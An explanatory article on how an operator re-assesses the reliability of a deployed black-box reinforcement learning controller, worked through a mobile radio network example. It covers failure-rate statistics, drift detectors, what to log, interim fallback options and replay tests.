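# Re-assessing the reliability of a deployed reinforcement learning system after performance drift is flagged

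## Reliability, drift and black-box policies

Reinforcement learning trains software to make long series of decisions by trial and error. The software acts, its surroundings respond, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the software to make the total reward as large as possible. The method suits control problems in which nobody can write down the right action in advance. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list stratospheric balloons, tokamak fusion reactors and the matching of drivers to riders at Lyft among its uses. They note that most deployed reinforcement learning systems stop learning when they enter service, while the world around them keeps changing.

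Somebody has to approve a reinforcement learning system before it is deployed, and they base that approval on how often it failed in trials under particular conditions. If a monitor later signals that the system no longer behaves as it did in those trials, the results may no longer apply. The operator then needs to find out how often the system fails now, often without being able to inspect its inner workings.

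### One controller and its failures

Radio networks give a concrete case. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a proposed certification pipeline for black-box policies, describe antenna tilt, transmit power and beam direction as jobs that telecoms firms expect reinforcement learning to take over in 6G networks. Picture a controller for a cluster of mobile cells. At each step it reads the load and signal quality in every cell and sets the tilt and power of every antenna. The *policy* is the rule that turns the reading into the setting, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. The *return* is the total reward over that run, which Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, write in its simplest form as

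G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Here the reward at each step could be the traffic that the cells carried, less a charge for the energy they used.

A high return does not show that a controller is reliable, because the vendor chose the reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game. A radio controller rewarded for traffic could likewise learn to cause heavy interference in neighbouring cells. GS and colleagues therefore separate the vendor's reward from the client's own targets and add a *safety cost*, a penalty that the client defines and adds up over the episode. The total must not exceed a set budget. For the radio controller, the safety cost might be one unit for every step on which interference in a neighbouring cell exceeds a legal limit.

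An episode fails if the controller misses the client's goal or exceeds the safety budget. The definition includes both conditions because a controller could score perfectly on safety alone by ending every episode at once, or on task completion alone while exceeding the interference ceiling every time.

Each episode now comes out as a pass or a fail, and the *failure probability* is the chance of a fail (reliability is one minus this). That chance belongs to a policy and a set of operating conditions taken together; a policy on its own does not have one. An invented example shows why, and its figures are purely illustrative. A network operator buys a controller from a vendor and tries it for 1,000 episodes before approving it:

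| Load | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 10 | 1.05% |
| Heavy | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Write h for the share of episodes that fall under heavy load. The overall failure probability is then roughly

p = (1 − h) × 1.05% + h × 20%

With h at 5%, as in the trials, p is 2%. Raise h to 30% and p is about 6.7%, though not one weight in the neural network has changed. (The 20% rests on only 50 episodes, so it is also the shakiest number in the table.)

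The operator had set an *acceptance limit* of 5% failed episodes and, separately, a confidence level of 95%. The limit is the highest failure rate the operator will tolerate. The confidence level applies to the *upper confidence bound* that the operator computes from the trials. If the trials were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true failure probability in at most 5% of the repetitions. The operator approves the controller only if the bound is within the limit, which is also the rule of GS and colleagues. For 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 2.9%, so the controller passed.

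The operator approved a way of behaving and a failure probability under stated conditions. Together these make up the *approved profile*, and the conditions in which the controller may run are its *operating domain*. *Drift* is a lasting departure from the approved profile, whatever the cause, such as an unannounced update by the vendor or a new stadium next to one of the masts. If a policy keeps learning in service, every update makes a new policy to which the old trials may not apply. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, goes from deployment to data collection for the next update in an hour and a half to two hours.

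### Why a classifier is easier to re-check

If the operator had instead bought a classifier that sorts photographs of masts into damaged and sound, it could respond to an alarm by having an engineer label a sample of 500 recent photographs and counting how often the engineer and the classifier disagree. The classifier's answer for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, and each answer can be marked right or wrong on its own.

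A policy has neither of these advantages. When the radio controller tilts an antenna down, phones at the edge of the cell move to a neighbouring cell, and that cell's load is part of what the controller reads at the next step. Behdin and colleagues describe the same loop across a whole city in Lyft's dispatch system, where assigning a driver to a rider moves the driver and so changes which matches are possible later. Recorded situations therefore cannot serve as a fixed test set as the photographs can, because they resulted from past behaviour, and a policy that now behaves differently will meet others.

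Mistakes build on one another for the same reason. Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the cascade: an early slip takes the learner into a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, and there it slips again. A rough calculation gives the scale. Let a policy err with a small probability ε at each of H steps, and suppose that it never recovers. An error at step t spoils the H − t steps that follow, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about

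ε(H − 1) + ε(H − 2) + … ≈ εH²/2

A classifier with the same error rate would get about εH answers wrong. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is 0.1 wrong answers, compared with up to 5 spoiled steps for the policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat the H² growth without further assumptions.

Errors can be far worse when actions are continuous settings, such as angles and power levels. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that execution errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. In their construction, the learner cannot use the recorded data to tell two systems apart, and the control that steadies one unsettles the other. In their numerical test on a deliberately hard system of this type,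 random control inputs and no control at all both began with larger errors than the trained policies but ended up doing better, because those errors did not accumulate. An assessor who graded the early decisions would have wrongly ranked the trained policies higher.

How far this applies to reinforcement learning depends on how the vendor trained the policy. The exponential result covers methods that learn only from recorded expert data, including reinforcement learning from fixed records. A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator has already met many of its own mistakes and may have learned to recover from them. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the growth stays limited when the expert's recorded behaviour covers a wide enough range of situations. Vendors tend not to disclose these training details, so the severity of the problem is hard to judge from outside. Compounding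 errors are a practical concern at least in robotics, where Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists them among the reasons why policies with impressive demonstrated skills are still unreliable in use.

Reward also arrives late. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that earns one point for each empty can it collects. A search that starts with a high battery never ends in a rescue, but it can leave the battery low. The next search may then run the battery flat, in which case the robot has to be rescued and loses three points. Whether either search was a mistake depends on the odds and on what the robot does afterwards.

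The radio controller also has no correct tilt against which an engineer can check each decision, and two quite different settings may both lead to a good episode. Each episode gets a single pass or fail verdict, however many times the controller moves an antenna. The operator's controller runs 100 episodes a day, so there are 100 verdicts a day.

According to *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, earlier recommendations on reliability metrics did not assume that a system would encounter observations unlike those in its training. The paper recommends tracking performance as a time series while the system operates.

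### What the assessor can reach

Much of this would be easier with the vendor's files to hand. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort evaluation techniques by the access that each one needs. Adapted to a controller, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| What the assessor holds | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Posing chosen situations, running whole episodes and counting failures; hunting for bad inputs by trial |
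| Action probabilities (how likely the policy is to take each possible action) | Seeing preferences shift before the usual action changes; a better-guided hunt for bad inputs; many methods of *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one policy would perform from records made while another was acting |
| Weights | Calculating which small change of input does most harm; studying the internal computation; checking whether the vendor has replaced the model |
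| Training records | Comparing today's conditions with those that training covered; reading the reward; tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

The rows are only partly cumulative. Access to weights includes the lower levels of access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats material such as training data separately, and an assessor may have either without the other.

The usual names for these levels of access (black-, grey- and white-box) can be confusing because sources define "grey-box" differently. Casper and colleagues and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as its probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean possession of deployment records, such as logs and configuration, with no view of the internals.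 An operator that logs the behaviour of a rented controller therefore has grey-box access under the forensic definition and black-box access under the other. Listing what the assessor holds is safer than relying on these names. For re-assessment, a *black box* is a model that the assessor can query but whose weights, training and internal workings stay hidden, even if the assessor has useful logs of its behaviour.

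Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. An assessor cannot try every input and has to guess which ones matter, so they miss unusual failures. The assessor also cannot test the parts of a system separately, for instance an input filter and the policy behind it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. When the assessor does find a failure, the outputs give little guidance on how to repair it. More generally, they argue that without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

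That does not contradict the 2.9% bound above, because the bound additionally assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions in which the controller will run. Under this assumption, 1,000 episodes support a statement about a rate, but not the statement that no disastrous input exists. Drift undermines the assumption, so the operator cannot simply carry the old bound forward.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blunt reply from a practitioner, mathbabe argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out where. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would, in mathbabe's view, have a conflict of interest. In response to the complaint about guessing inputs, mathbabe says that working auditors use all the historical data they can get, so they examine how a system treated actual people.

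The first half of that reply is still strong after drift is flagged. An operator can check whether the failure probability exceeds 5% by counting failed episodes, without inspecting the controller's weights. The appeal to historical data is weaker here, since the older records describe the controller and its load before the drift. The operator also has to decide what to do next, which depends on the cause. It might keep a controller that fails only under heavy load running at ordinary load, whereas one that the vendor has altered may need approval from scratch. However, much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues concerns image and language models. For reinforcement learning, they make the narrower claim that access to an agent's internals helps in building stronger attacks on it.

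Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum and would add further access where the question requires it. Two of their arguments for query access apply well to a controller. The evidence definitely comes from the system under test, and an assessor can repeat the same test after the vendor rebuilds the model. They concede that queries cannot show whether the developer followed good practice.

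Vendors have commercial reasons to offer only minimal access. GS and colleagues report that vendors often deliver policies as sealed programs or remote interfaces to protect their intellectual property, and that telecoms operators often run equipment from several vendors side by side. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes AI companies in general restricting access to data and architecture more as competition increases. Privacy and security concerns also limit access, as Cen and Alur point out, and so do auditors' limited budgets and expertise.

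Casper and colleagues propose ways to guard against leaks. A vendor could run the assessor's analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave, and let the assessor first develop those analyses on a mock version of the model. Or auditors could work on the vendor's premises under confidentiality terms, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Little of this is routine yet. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access to the most advanced AI models still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries. A network operator is better placed than most outsiders because it can write access into the purchase contract before signing.

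### The flag

In the example, the operator's vendor supplies the controller as a remote service. The operator's equipment sends observations to the service and receives antenna settings. The operator logs both, along with the outcome of every episode. It has also kept the simpler rule-based controller that previously ran the network as a *fallback controller*, which can take over when the policy is not allowed to act.

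Some time after approval, the monitor raises a *flag* to signal that drift has probably occurred. In a window of 200 episodes, covering two days of operation, 14 episodes (7%) have failed. The failure rate in the approval trials was 2%, and the acceptance limit is 5%.

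## Checking the alarm and limiting harm in the meantime

Before doing any statistics, the operator's engineers should reread the 14 failed records, because a logging fault can raise the same flag as a controller fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists late telemetry among the problems that appear in deployment but never in training. In the radio network, an interference reading that arrives late could end up in the next episode's record and make a success look like a failure. Suppose the engineers find no such fault and all 14 failures are real.

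### Two questions about fourteen failures

At the old failure rate of 2%, a window of 200 episodes would contain four failures on average. The chance of 14 or more is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 14, …, 200

which comes to about 0.00006, or one in 17,000. The 2% was only an estimate, so it is worth repeating the sum with 2.9%, the upper confidence bound from the approval trials. The chance is then about 0.2%, which is still very small. Something has almost certainly changed.

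It is less clear whether the change will last. The calculation assumes that every episode has the same, independent chance of failure, but radio traffic doesn't fit that assumption. If a festival had raised the share of heavy-load episodes from 5% to 30% for two days, the expected number of failures, based on the approval figures, would be 13 or 14 in 200 episodes, even with no fault in the controller. This would not count as drift if conditions returned to normal after the festival. The load readings for those two days are in the log, so the engineers can check within the hour whether the load rose.

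The operator also needs to know whether the failure probability is now above the acceptance limit of 5%, and the same 14 failures are not enough to tell. The exact 90% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval, computed directly from the binomial distribution) runs from 4.3% to 10.7%, which includes the limit. If the failure probability were 4.3%, a window would contain 14 or more failures only 5% of the time, and if it were 10.7%, a window would contain 14 or fewer only 5% of the time. Even a controller whose failure probability was exactly 5% would produce 14 or more failures in about 13% of windows.

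So the operator cannot claim either that the controller has broken the limit or that it is within the limit. The operator's own approval rule required evidence that the controller was within the limit. The upper end of the interval is a 95% upper confidence bound of the type used at approval, and at 10.7% it is more than twice the limit, so the operator would not have approved the controller on these 200 episodes alone.

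Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, build a similar separation into an automatic rule. They tested it on an ordinary classifier that predicts which borrowers will default, using 1.35 million loans in yearly windows. One score measures how far the applicants' data have moved since the previous window, and others measure whether the model has become worse at ranking borrowers or estimating probabilities. When the data have moved moderately, the rule changes nothing unless the probability estimates have also deteriorated. Compared with retraining every year, a selected version of the rule scored about 73% lower on the paper's own cost scale, with a modest loss in ranking quality. The separation is incomplete because, above a higher drift threshold, the rule retrains the model even if neither measure of performance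 has crossed its alarm level.

### Repeated looks

The figure of one in 17,000 applies to a single window chosen in advance, but a monitor checks many windows. Suppose the operator's monitor counts the failures among the latest 200 episodes once a day and raises a flag at 14 or more. If the controller's failure rate were still 2%, the chance of a false flag during a year would be at most 365 × 0.00006, or about 2.2%, which is low enough that the flag is still good evidence that the rate has risen.

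A more sensitive threshold would often cause false alarms. At the 2% failure rate, the chance of eight or more failures in 200 is 4.9%, which many people would accept as a significance level for a single test. But a month contains 15 separate two-day windows, and the chance that at least one reaches eight failures is about 53%.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) describes the tradeoffs between two ways to limit false alarms from a monitor that runs indefinitely. A designer can cap the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, or set the average time between false alarms. The second option guarantees that a false alarm will eventually come, but it usually detects real changes faster. An operator that wants to learn of problems within days will probably prefer it, and then has to expect some false alarms and avoid tying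 drastic, irreversible measures to the monitor's alarms.

### A test on rewards within the episode

An operator who only counts failed episodes ignores most of the recorded data. A controller could earn slightly less reward at each step for weeks before many more episodes fail. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for this kind of decline. The test assumes that the policy no longer learns and that the operator has *reference episodes*, recorded while the policy was working properly, but it does not need access to the policy.

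Let X be the rewards of one episode, listed in order from step 1 to step T. From the reference episodes, the assessor estimates the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ. This is a T × T table. Its diagonal holds the variance of the reward at each step, and the other entries measure how strongly the rewards at two different steps rise and fall together. The test then computes a single number,

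s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Greenberg, in a plain-language summary of the work, describes this as a weighted mean in which the weights are the row sums of Σ⁻¹. If s falls below a threshold, the test declares a deterioration. The same formula extends to several episodes in a row, or to an episode that has not finished.

In a made-up episode with two steps, the first reward has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 100, and the two are uncorrelated, so the weights are 1 and 0.01. If a fault lowers both rewards by one unit, the plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is easy to miss. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Relative to the standard deviation, the fall is about five times as large in the weighted sum as in the plain total.

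If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often than the weighted sum. Real rewards are seldom normal, but Greenberg and Mannor prove that even without normality, the weighted sum detects a uniform fall at least as well as the plain mean once the record is long enough. For falls that affect only part of the episode, they offer a variant that adds up only the worst-looking steps.

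The assessor sets the alarm threshold using a bootstrap, a simulation that reuses recorded data. The assessor draws whole reference episodes at random, allowing repeats, and joins them into an artificial run in which nothing has changed. They then test the run at every point where the live monitor would and record the most alarming result. After many such runs, they choose the threshold that would have raised an alarm in 5% of them. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one, and the 5% false-alarm rate covers all the tests in a run together.

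Greenberg and Mannor tried the method in three simulated control tasks, with 100 runs for each altered version of a task:

| Environment | Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per run | Looks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pendulum upright | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-dimensional cheetah run fast | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 40 |
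| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 10 |

In runs with no change, the false-alarm rate was close to the 5% target. Greenberg and Mannor then altered the tasks, for instance by raising the control cost, a penalty on each control movement. They report that their tests caught the higher control costs in every run, usually within a few episodes. A plain test on mean reward did very poorly. In Pendulum, it missed the deterioration even when the control cost had tripled. More data sometimes made the plain test worse. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, it did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because it gives the noisier later rewards the same weight as the earlier ones.

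The shortened pendulum is the most instructive case for an assessor. In Pendulum, the variance at one step can be 100,000 times the variance at another, so the steps with the least variance dominate the weighted sum. When the researchers shortened the pole, the mean reward rose, but rewards at some heavily weighted steps fell and the test raised an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor consider this a strength because the test detects a small change before it becomes harmful. That seems right for an early warning, but it means that an alarm from this test doesn't prove that the policy now performs worse, even though they designed the test to detect deterioration. A longer pole caused the opposite problem, as some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted sum was unreliable. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running the new test alongside standard ones, and the combination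 worked in every scenario they tried.

The radio operator could use this test even if the vendor keeps the reward secret, because it works on any signal the operator records step by step, such as the operator's own safety cost with the sign reversed. The 1,000 approval episodes could serve as the reference, since 300 were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah. The operator would have to change the false-alarm setting, because at 100 episodes a day, a 5% chance of a false alarm in every 50 episodes means roughly one false alarm every ten days. The bootstrap also assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. A network with quiet Sundays and crowded match days breaks that assumption unless the operator sorts the reference episodes by type of day.

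### Detectors that also follow behaviour

Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, designed a detector for controllers much like the operator's. Their *Composite Drift Index* is the average of three scores:

- **Performance.** How far figures such as throughput and delay have moved from their reference values, allowing for the usual variation in each figure and the correlations between them.
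- **Behaviour.** How much the present mix of situations and actions differs from the mix in the reference data.
- **Uncertainty.** How far the policy's uncertainty about its own outputs has moved from its reference level. This score counts only at set intervals, or when one of the others has crossed its threshold.

The uncertainty score requires the policy to be an *evidential network*. An ordinary network returns an action, or a probability for each action. An evidential network also returns a measure of how much evidence its training gave it for that answer. For a choice among K actions, the uncertainty is K/S, where S is the total evidence. With three actions and total evidence of 30, the uncertainty is 0.1, and it rises to 0.5 if the evidence drops to 6. Ameur and colleagues had to rebuild the output layers of their test policies to get these numbers. The vendor's service doesn't return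 them, so the operator could compute the performance and behaviour scores from its logs but would have to leave out uncertainty. The researchers plot the three scores separately but don't report how accurate the index is when one is missing, so the effect of leaving out uncertainty is unknown.

Ameur and colleagues tested the index in a simulated network that shares its capacity among three types of service, and report an accuracy of 0.906. Three rival detectors, adapted from other fields, scored 0.722, 0.812 and 0.698. The abstract gives a gain of up to 23.4%, which is hard to reproduce from these accuracies because the largest gap is 20.8 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms. The weakest rival was a reward-based detector taken from Greenberg's work, and only 57% of its alarms were correct. They describe it as tracking declines in episodic return. If they gave it only the total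 reward for each episode, they left out the weighting within the episode that gives the original test its power.

A bigger worry for re-assessment is that the index's reference data change. As long as the index stays below its threshold, the algorithm updates the reference with current data. This suits a network that changes with the seasons, but a slow decline could enter the reference gradually and never raise an alarm. The operator needs to know whether the controller has left the approved profile, so at least one monitor should compare current data with data frozen at approval.

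Monitoring behaviour can give earlier warning than monitoring reward. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the step-by-step interaction between a policy and its environment. Across 168 trials with deliberate disturbances, its median delay was 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a monitor that tracked reward. The alarm rule was a simple limit of three standard deviations, so the result doesn't show how Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test would have compared.

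An assessor who can't see the model's internals could also try the method Lee and Shim (2025) describe in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*. They treat an episode as a string of states, like letters in a word, and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a recent episode into an older one (the edit distance). The method needs neither rewards nor a model of the environment, but the radio operator would first have to sort its continuous load readings into a few levels. A large edit distance also doesn't show whether performance has improved or worsened, since a controller that had become better at handling crowds would also produce one.

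### Bias in the window that raised the flag

The operator is looking at this window only because it contained many failures, and that selection biases the 7% estimate of the new failure rate upwards. If the true failure probability is exactly 5%, most windows contain fewer than 14 failures and raise no flag, while the windows that do reach 14 have an average failure rate of 7.65%.

Frequent checking makes the estimate even less informative. If the monitor recounted after every episode, the count could rise by only one at a time, so the first flag would always come at 14 failures. The operator would see a failure rate of 7% whether the true rate was 4% or 15%.

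The window can also understate the current failure rate, because it may contain episodes from before the change. If the change came halfway through, about two of the failures would fall in the first 100 episodes and about 12 in the last 100, so the current failure rate would be about 12%. The 90% interval of 4.3% to 10.7% accounts for neither problem, because it assumes that the window was chosen without regard to its contents and that the failure probability was constant throughout.

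Saha and Ramdas give a method for estimating when the change began. It tests each possible starting time before the alarm and keeps those consistent with the data. It works with any detector that the assessor can rerun on simulated data. The resulting set of times is reliable only if the change really came before the alarm, because if the alarm was false, no earlier time can be correct. Saha and Ramdas prove that this condition is unavoidable for a monitor that is bound to raise a false alarm eventually.

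Earlier methods correct the estimated average after an alarm from CUSUM, a classic detector that adds up small departures until the total crosses a limit. These corrections rely on large samples and particular statistical distributions. It is simpler for the operator to treat the flagged window only as an alarm and estimate the failure probability from episodes that begin after the flag. The number of episodes needed depends on the pass mark.

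### What to save before changing anything

Almost every precaution that the operator might now take alters the system or stops part of the record. So the engineers should first copy whatever would let them reconstruct the past few weeks:

- **Version.** Any identifier that the service returns with its answers, together with a written request that the vendor keep the current version available.
- **Configuration.** The limits on tilt and power, the antenna software, any filter between the policy and the antennas, and the monitor's own threshold.
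- **Inputs.** The exact observations sent to the service, with their times, before any rounding or cleaning.
- **Actions.** Both the settings that the policy returned and the settings that the antennas applied, because the two may differ.
- **Outcomes.** The traffic carried and the safety cost at each step, and the final verdict on each episode.
- **Takeovers.** Every occasion on which the fallback controller or a person stepped in, with the time and the reason.

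The records from the approval trials belong in the same archive, since every later comparison depends on them. The model version is the easiest item to lose. If the system runs as a remote service, the vendor can replace the model overnight, perhaps in a well-meant response to the flag, and the operator could then no longer test the controller that failed.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a central store for logs and reference data. When their system detects drift, it hands control to a rule-based fallback and immediately begins retraining the policy. The fallback protects the network, but retraining produces a new policy before anyone has assessed the old one. An operator that adopts this design should at least archive the old policy before retraining starts.

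### Running the network in the meantime

The operator doesn't yet know whether the controller is acceptable, and collecting enough fresh evidence will take time. Meanwhile the network has to run somehow. The main choices differ in the harm they prevent and in what they stop the operator from learning:

| Interim choice | Harm it prevents | Evidence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under closer watch | None at first; it shortens any further decline | None |
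| Narrow the operating domain | Failures under the excluded conditions | New episodes under those conditions |
| Use the fallback controller | All failures that the policy would cause | All new outcomes under the policy |
| Run the policy without letting it act | The same failures as the fallback prevents | All new outcomes, though its proposed actions remain on record |
| Return to an earlier version | Failures that an update introduced | New episodes with the current version, and possibly all access to it |

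The operator can estimate the harm of leaving the system running. At 100 episodes a day, a failure rate of 7% means seven failed episodes a day, about five more than before. Over the 90% interval, the daily excess ranges from about two to nine, subject to the reservations above about that interval. If a failure means a few dropped calls, a week of extra failures may be acceptable in return for good evidence, but breaching a legal interference limit is more serious. Closer monitoring also needs a stopping point that the operator sets in advance, such as a number of failures in one day that triggers a switch to the fallback, because otherwise it will tend to run much longer than planned.

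Narrowing the domain is attractive when the failures cluster. Half of the failures in the approval trials came under heavy load. If most of the 14 recent failures did too, the operator could give heavy-load periods to the fallback and keep the policy for ordinary ones. But the operator would then learn nothing new about how the policy performs under heavy load, where more evidence is needed most. A policy running near the heavy-load threshold could also push a neighbouring cell over it and trigger a switch mid-episode, and that episode would not count as evidence about either controller. Where possible, the operator should wait until an episode ends before switching.

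Switching to the fallback stops the policy's failures, but the fallback can also fail. The operator trusts it because it ran the network for years, though conditions may have changed since then. If a new stadium caused the flagged drift, for example, the fallback has never handled that stadium's crowds either. Before relying on it fully, the operator should check the fallback's recent record or monitor its first days as closely as the policy was monitored.

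While the fallback is in charge, the policy can run in *shadow mode*, where it receives live readings and proposes settings that the equipment records but does not apply. This is safe and takes few resources. It can show that the policy now proposes strange settings, but not what those settings would have done, since each new reading reflects the fallback's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may pass in shadow mode and then fail in a limited live release, because a policy that acts changes the data it later receives.

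The operator could use a limited live release as a compromise here too. It might give the policy ten randomly chosen episodes a day and the fallback the other 90. At a 7% failure rate, the policy would then fail less than once a day on average, and the random choice would keep the sample representative of network conditions. But evidence would accumulate ten times more slowly. The textbook recommends strict thresholds for withdrawing a policy during such a release.

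Rolling back to an earlier version works if the vendor's update caused the trouble and the vendor still has the old model. If a change in the surroundings caused it instead, the earlier version may fail just as often, and the operator will have lost time and the chance to observe the current version. An operator that rolls back should ask the vendor to keep both versions running, even if only one controls antennas.

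The right choice depends mostly on how bad a failure is and whether anyone can undo it. Greenberg suggests responding to an alarm by passing control to a human driver or referring a patient to a doctor, and few people in such settings would wait for a narrower confidence interval. For a radio network whose failures are mostly recoverable, narrowing the domain seems a better starting point if the logs show where the failures occur. If they don't, the operator can't tell where to draw the boundary, and the fallback with a small live sample is safer.

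### Predicting a failure before the episode ends

An operator that leaves the policy in charge could limit the harm further by predicting failures while an episode is still running. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that does this using *Q-values*, the policy's estimates of the total reward that will follow each action it could take now. The monitor rounds these values and groups together states with the same rounded values, which in one task reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. At every step, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) estimates the probability of a safety violation from the groups that the episode has visited so far.

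The monitor also computes an interval around this probability, and the user chooses whether the upper end, the probability itself or the lower end must cross the alarm threshold. Using the upper end gives the earliest warnings but the most false alarms. Moving down to the probability and then to the lower end delays warnings and reduces false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the upper end for safety. The interval should be interpreted with some caution because it measures agreement among the trees. Its width shrinks with the square root of their number, so adding trees would narrow it without adding any information about the policy.

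In tests on balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill and driving on a simulated highway, SMARLA predicted violations about halfway through the episode with few false alarms. That would often leave time for a fallback controller to take over.

SMARLA needs the policy's Q-values, which estimate the value of each possible action, so it isn't a black-box method for the radio operator. The researchers call it one because it needs neither the policy's weights nor its training data, and their definition of black-box access includes Q-values. But a vendor that sells a sealed controller has little reason to reveal Q-values, and many policies don't compute them. SMARLA also assumes a short list of possible actions and a policy without randomness, whereas the radio controller chooses tilt angles and power levels on continuous scales.

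Even with Q-values, the operator would be short of examples. For the pole task, the researchers trained the monitor on 2,200 episodes, 215 of them unsafe. The operator has 34 failures, 20 from the approval trials and 14 from the flagged window. The method also assumes that the patterns that preceded earlier violations will precede later ones, and drift puts that assumption in doubt.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) addresses changing conditions with a monitor that uses the outcome of each episode to refit its last layer, keeping the rest fixed. But the monitor needs access to the policy's internal features, which makes it even less feasible for the operator to use than SMARLA.

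Agia's approach, developed for robot arms, needs no examples of failures, so the shortage of them is not an obstacle. It combines a monitor for behaviour that is inconsistent from moment to moment with one for lack of progress on the task. The radio operator could build a rough equivalent from its logs by watching for antenna settings that swing back and forth and for traffic that falls well below the level expected at that point in the episode. If either warning triggers the fallback, the log should record a takeover rather than a success, because nobody knows how the episode would have ended without it.

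## Finding out what changed without seeing inside the model

What new evidence the operator needs depends on why the failures rose. If the vendor has replaced the policy, the 1,000 approval episodes come from a controller that no longer runs the network, and the operator has to start again. If only the load has changed, the operator can still use most of those episodes.

### What might have changed

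Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the world around a deployed policy changes: the policy's own actions alter it, as do outside forces such as seasons and ageing hardware, people revise the goal, and situations arise that training never covered. An assessor who can't see inside the system also has to consider whether the vendor changed the policy, a sensor failed, or somebody started counting failures differently.

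| What changed | Example in the radio network | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The vendor updates it, lets it keep learning, compresses it or moves it to new serving software | New episodes under every condition in the operating domain |
| Dynamics | A new tower block blocks the signal along a street, so the same tilt has a different effect | New episodes wherever the effect differs |
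| Mix of conditions | Heavy load becomes more common | More episodes under the conditions that have become common |
| Sensors | A faulty counter reports half the true load | A short run after repair, to confirm that the old results apply again |
| Goal | The operator lowers the interference ceiling | None, if the logs hold the interference readings |
| Counting | A software release starts to record abandoned episodes as failures | None, if the logs hold the raw outcomes |

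Compression usually means *quantization*, which stores each of the network's weights in fewer bits so that the network needs fewer resources to run. New serving software can change a policy's outputs even when the weights stay the same.

If the goal or counting rule has changed, engineers can rescore the old episodes under the new definition. They should also score the episodes in the flagged window under the definition used at approval, which is quick and needs nothing from the vendor.

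One cause can produce another. For example, an updated policy that tilts antennas down too readily can create more heavy load in neighbouring cells.

The operator should also test the policy before drawing conclusions about the network. Lee and Shim, whose edit-distance detector compares sequences of states, reason that if the policy is fixed and the sequences change, the dynamics have probably changed. That reasoning fails if the vendor has replaced the policy without telling the operator. Lee and Shim tried their method in a small maze where each move went in the intended direction with a probability of 80%, and then disturbed the probabilities. With a policy that always chose the same move in the same square, most of their measures detected most of the disturbances. But a larger disturbance didn't always produce a larger distance. The average Levenshtein distance from the best path was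 2.65 with no disturbance, 2.19 at a noise level of 0.2 and 3.05 at 0.3. They also warn that detection is harder when the policy is random.

### Replaying stored readings

The simplest way to test the policy is to send readings from the approval logs to the vendor's service again and compare the new settings with the recorded ones. The operator can do this without adjusting the antennas. Because the readings are identical, a change in the surroundings, such as a new stadium, can't explain a difference in the settings. The difference must come from a change in the policy, the software that serves it or the processing between the service and the log.

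For a policy with no randomness and no memory, one query per reading is enough. The engineers still need a small tolerance, because different hardware can produce slightly different numbers. They can set it by sending the same reading many times today and measuring how much the answers vary.

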